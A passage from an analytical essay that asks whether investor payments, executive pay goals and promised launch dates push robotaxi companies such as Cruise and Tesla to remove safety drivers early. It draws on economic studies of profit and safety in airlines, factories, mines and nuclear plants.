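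The sum would have paid for safety drivers in 400 cars for almost 18 years, at the $76 million a year estimated earlier, so it was a far stronger financial reason to remove drivers than their wages were. But it was an investment, and SoftBank would have received shares in return. GM quickly replaced the money, which suggests that Cruise could have gotten it anyway, although Cruise's managers couldn't have counted on that in 2021.

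The timing doesn't suggest that the money rushed Cruise. It was on offer from 2018 and Cruise planned to launch in 2019, but the company didn't carry its first driverless passengers in San Francisco until November 2021. Permits or software that plainly wasn't good enough may have caused part of that delay, but Cruise still missed its own target by about two years with $1.35 billion on offer. The payment also can't explain why Cruise kept its cars running after the crash in October 2023, because SoftBank had left a year and a half earlier.

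Cruise's internal safety reviews from 2021 would be the best evidence of whether the company lowered its standard for removing safety drivers as the payment came closer.

### Tesla's million robotaxis

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to 423.7 million shares for Elon Musk, the chief executive, with about 77% of the votes in favour. Under the terms in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), Musk can earn the shares in 12 equal blocks. Each block requires Tesla to reach a higher market value, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last. Tesla must also have met some of 12 operating goals: any one for the first block, any two for the second, and so on. One goal is "1 Million Robotaxis in Commercial Operation".

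To meet the goal, Tesla must average at least a million robotaxis a day over three consecutive months. A vehicle counts only if it runs on Tesla's driving software and is "used to offer transportation services without a human driver in the vehicle". Even without this requirement, Tesla would have to remove safety drivers to reach that scale, because staffing a million cars for 16 hours a day would cost about $190 billion a year at $32.50 an hour. The goal has no safety condition.

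Under the definition, it isn't obvious whether the monitors in the passenger seats of Tesla's first Austin robotaxis would count as "a human driver". Tesla's disinterested directors have the final say on how to interpret the goals, as long as they act in good faith.

A goal that Tesla has met is "forever deemed achieved". Putting safety drivers back would therefore set Musk back on the goal of a million robotaxis only if Tesla did it before reaching that number.

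The second term covers events outside Tesla's control, including government restrictions on robotaxis. If such an event makes one of the newer product goals much harder to reach, Musk can, starting in September 2028, earn shares based on market value alone. A voluntary return of safety drivers presumably wouldn't qualify, since Tesla controls that decision. On paper, Musk does better if a regulator orders Tesla to bring drivers back than if Tesla does so voluntarily. This may never matter in practice, because Tesla would have to hold its market value at the required level for a year, which would be hard with its robotaxis off the road.

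The award is a weaker motive than its size suggests. If Tesla's share price doubled from its level on the grant date, one block would be worth about $11.8 billion after the deduction for the starting price. But Musk can earn the first block without meeting the robotaxi goal, and strictly speaking he needs that goal only for the last one. He could instead meet the goal of delivering 20 million vehicles, and Tesla has already delivered more than 10 million. He also normally has to stay until at least March 2033 to keep any shares he earns, which gives him a reason to avoid a crash that would damage Tesla before then.

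A million robotaxis is also more than 220 times the size of Waymo's driverless fleet in November 2026. Removing the monitors from a few cars in Austin brought Tesla almost no closer to that number. The award may well affect how hard Tesla pushes towards driverless operation in general, but it does little to explain why Tesla removed monitors when it did.

### Launch dates promised to investors

Companies also put pressure on themselves by announcing dates. On Tesla's investor call in July 2025, Musk celebrated the first paid rides in Austin "with no one in driver's seat", according to the transcript published by AlphaStreet. The driver's seat was empty, but the monitor sat in the front passenger seat. As with Cruise's Houston cars in 2024, a company can empty the driver's seat as promised and still keep a person in the car.

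Musk also forecast that unsupervised driving would be available to about half of the US population by the end of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Tesla, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call*, an AI-generated summary of the call. The summary also reports more than 7,000 autonomous miles without an intervention or a safety incident. This is limited evidence, because by a standard statistical rule, a clean record over 7,000 miles is compatible with a true rate of one incident every 2,300 miles.

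| Company | Public target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Commercial service from 2019 | Charged for driverless rides from June 2022 |
| Ford, through Argo AI | Driverless technology on the market by 2021 | Closed Argo in October 2022 |
| Motional | Driverless service in 2023, then 2024, then 2026 | Launched in December 2026 |
| Tesla | Unsupervised driving for about half of Americans by the end of 2025 | Austin fleet apparently without monitors by August 2026 |

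Tesla's Austin fleet did not seem to be running fully unsupervised until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 2 December the company announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear how many of those miles were supervised.

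All four companies missed their dates. If a public promise were enough to make a company remove its safety drivers, at least one of them should have launched on time. Companies generally seem to prefer launching late to running cars they know can't handle the driving, and investors seem to tolerate the delays.

The companies may still have rushed, because the original dates may have been so optimistic that even a launch two years late was too early. A deadline could also weaken other safeguards long before anyone considers removing the safety driver. Uber ATG's planned launch, for example, may have contributed to the company's decision to cut the second operator.

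### Airlines near their targets

Economists have studied financial pressure and safety for much longer in industries with more companies and more accidents. The best-known airline study is by Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, who used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

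The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, whether it flew in Alaska, and the year. Using the previous year's margin avoids the problem that accidents reduce profits.

Rose estimated b at −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, could expect 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The standard error was 0.537, so on this estimate alone the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when she compared each airline with its own long-run average. That result counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that good managers make airlines both profitable and safe.

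The effect was strongest for small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggested this might be because regulators watch large airlines more closely, or because large airlines can raise money more easily. She also studied incidents, hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, although airlines differ in how much they report.

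Several earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose thought their samples were too small, and when she split her own data into shorter periods, her results became inconclusive too.

A later study by Madsen, at Brigham Young University, compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with a target based on each airline's recent past. Airlines were least safe when their profits were close to the target. For every 10% that an airline was above or below it, an accident was 7% less likely, according to BYU. Madsen didn't think managers were consciously cutting safety to reach the target.

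Rose's estimates imply that an airline doing very badly financially should be more dangerous than average, while Madsen's imply that it should be safer. If Madsen is right, the risk at a robotaxi company would be greatest when a launch date or an investor's payment looks just within reach. A company that is hopelessly late would have less reason to cut corners to meet a date.

### Factories, lenders and mines

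*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied injuries to workers at 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. A typical increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed by 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, so it is less likely that the injuries caused the debt. The link between cash and injuries was less robust, and it disappeared when the paper compared each workplace only with itself over time.

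Companies with a lot of debt differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have loans falling due. Swings in oil prices changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. The results implied that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%.

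Those are fairly good tests, although the oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. By contrast, Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the earlier sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

Pressure from lenders may have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how they operate. Safety for ordinary employees got worse, and the paper attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. A robotaxi unit whose owner is losing patience is in a somewhat similar position, though its owner also bears the consequences of a crash.

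The most useful study for robotaxis may be *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which separates two kinds of financial pressure on mines. When world metal prices rose, American metal mines had more money but also more to gain from every extra hour of digging, and injuries and safety violations increased substantially. When mines got more cash without extra output becoming more valuable, injuries went down.

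A lack of money made mines more dangerous, but the chance to make a lot of money had a larger effect. The attraction of growth might also explain why Waymo was slow to leave the freeways in the autumn of 2026, which a lack of money can't.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

After governments deregulated many American electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The other half kept regulated prices, which created something close to an experiment on how profit affects safety. People worried that the new owners would compromise safety to increase profits.

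*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents, since a reactor can't sell electricity while it is shut down.

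*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* examined unplanned emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement after correcting what it described as problems in the data and methods of such studies. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 made the effect statistically insignificant, so the result is a weak improvement or none. Neither study supports the original fear that owners chasing profits would make reactors more dangerous.

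A single bad event can stop all the income from a reactor, as it can from a driverless fleet. But a national regulator provides constant, expert supervision of reactors, while a robotaxi company decides much more for itself.

### What carries over to robotaxis

None of these studies covers robotaxi companies, so their numbers don't apply directly. Rose's main measure was operating margin, but Cruise spent about $32 for every dollar of revenue in 2023, and a change of 7.6 percentage points would be negligible for a company like that. A robotaxi unit depends on its owner's continued funding, so the studies of debt, cash and lenders are closer to its situation than the airline study is.

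They also measure a different kind of safety decision. A factory under financial pressure can put off maintenance, shorten training or hold fewer safety committee meetings. Each cut looks small, and the harm may take years to appear, which Cohn and Wardlaw think makes such spending vulnerable. Removing a safety driver, by contrast, is a visible decision that engineers, executives and often a regulator have to approve.

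If financial pressure works in robotaxi companies as it does in factories, it may therefore affect less visible work before it affects the decision to remove drivers. Uber ATG had plenty of operators but rarely reviewed the videos of them at work. A company might also test a software update for one week instead of three, or give remote assistance staff more cars to look after. When it later decides whether to remove drivers, it may rely on evidence that these savings have weakened. It could then apply the right standard honestly and still remove the drivers too soon.

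A study like Rose's, which covered 726 airline-years, would be hard to do for robotaxis. To have a good chance of detecting a 7.4% difference in crash rates between two groups of companies driving the same distance, a researcher would need about 2,650 crashes in each group. Serious robotaxi crashes are far too rare for that. Counting minor crashes would raise the same problem Rose had with incidents, since companies may differ in what they report.

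### The case that risk makes operators careful

A robotaxi executive could fairly object that this account omits the biggest incentive, which is to avoid a bad crash. Such a crash can lead to lawsuits, the loss of permits and the end of the program, as the industry has known since Cruise. On this view, operators should be more careful than the public needs them to be, because they could lose everything over a crash that accounts for a small share of the country's road deaths.

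The SoftBank deal gives a rough idea of how strong this argument is. SoftBank's price valued Cruise at about $11.5 billion. Suppose early removal brings a net gain of B but adds x to the chance of a crash that destroys a program worth V. Early removal pays only if

B > x × V

SoftBank was buying shares with its $1.35 billion, so the deal was worth less to Cruise than a gift of that size. With a gift, Cruise would have gained by removing its drivers early as long as this added less than about 12 percentage points to the chance of losing the company. If the benefit of having SoftBank's money, rather than raising it elsewhere, was $100 million, the limit falls to about 0.9 points. An owner who expects to keep the program therefore has good reason to be careful, even when offered a large payment.

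Companies' actions provide some evidence for this. They missed their launch dates, and Waymo restricted its freeway driving within a day in May 2026. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth less. A typical difference in injury rates was associated with a 6.1% difference in value, so investors may punish poor safety even without a disaster.

The argument is much weaker for a program that is about to close. Suppose its owner has an 80% chance of closing it if the safety drivers stay, but only a 50% chance if the cars go driverless. A manager who cares only about the program's survival should then remove the drivers unless this adds more than 60 percentage points to the chance of a fatal setback:

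(1 − x) × 50% > 20%

Here x is the chance that a crash ends a program the owner would otherwise have kept. The owner and the public would not accept such a gamble, but the manager has little left to lose. Rose mentions the same idea as one reason an airline close to bankruptcy might take more risks.

Cruise's last months count against the theory. By October 2024, GM's latest payment was running out and Cruise badly needed to show progress, so it had an obvious motive to remove the safety driver from the passenger seat of its Houston cars. It kept the driver, although it may not have been free to take that risk, because it had new managers by then and regulators were watching.

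Argo AI fits the theory better, because it removed drivers from some of its cars in May 2022, five months before it closed. But nobody has shown that Argo relaxed its safety standard to do so, and only employees rode in those cars.

Comparing launches within one company could be a fairer test of whether deadlines lower safety standards than comparing one company with another. Waymo has opened service in many cities, some presumably under more time pressure than others. If its cars had more crashes or blocked more roads in the first months after rushed openings than after others, on similar streets and with the same software, that would be evidence that the deadlines had lowered the standard. Waymo could make this comparison today from its own records. An outsider would need to know which dates Waymo had promised to whom, and what its engineers had thought of each city the week before it removed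 the drivers.
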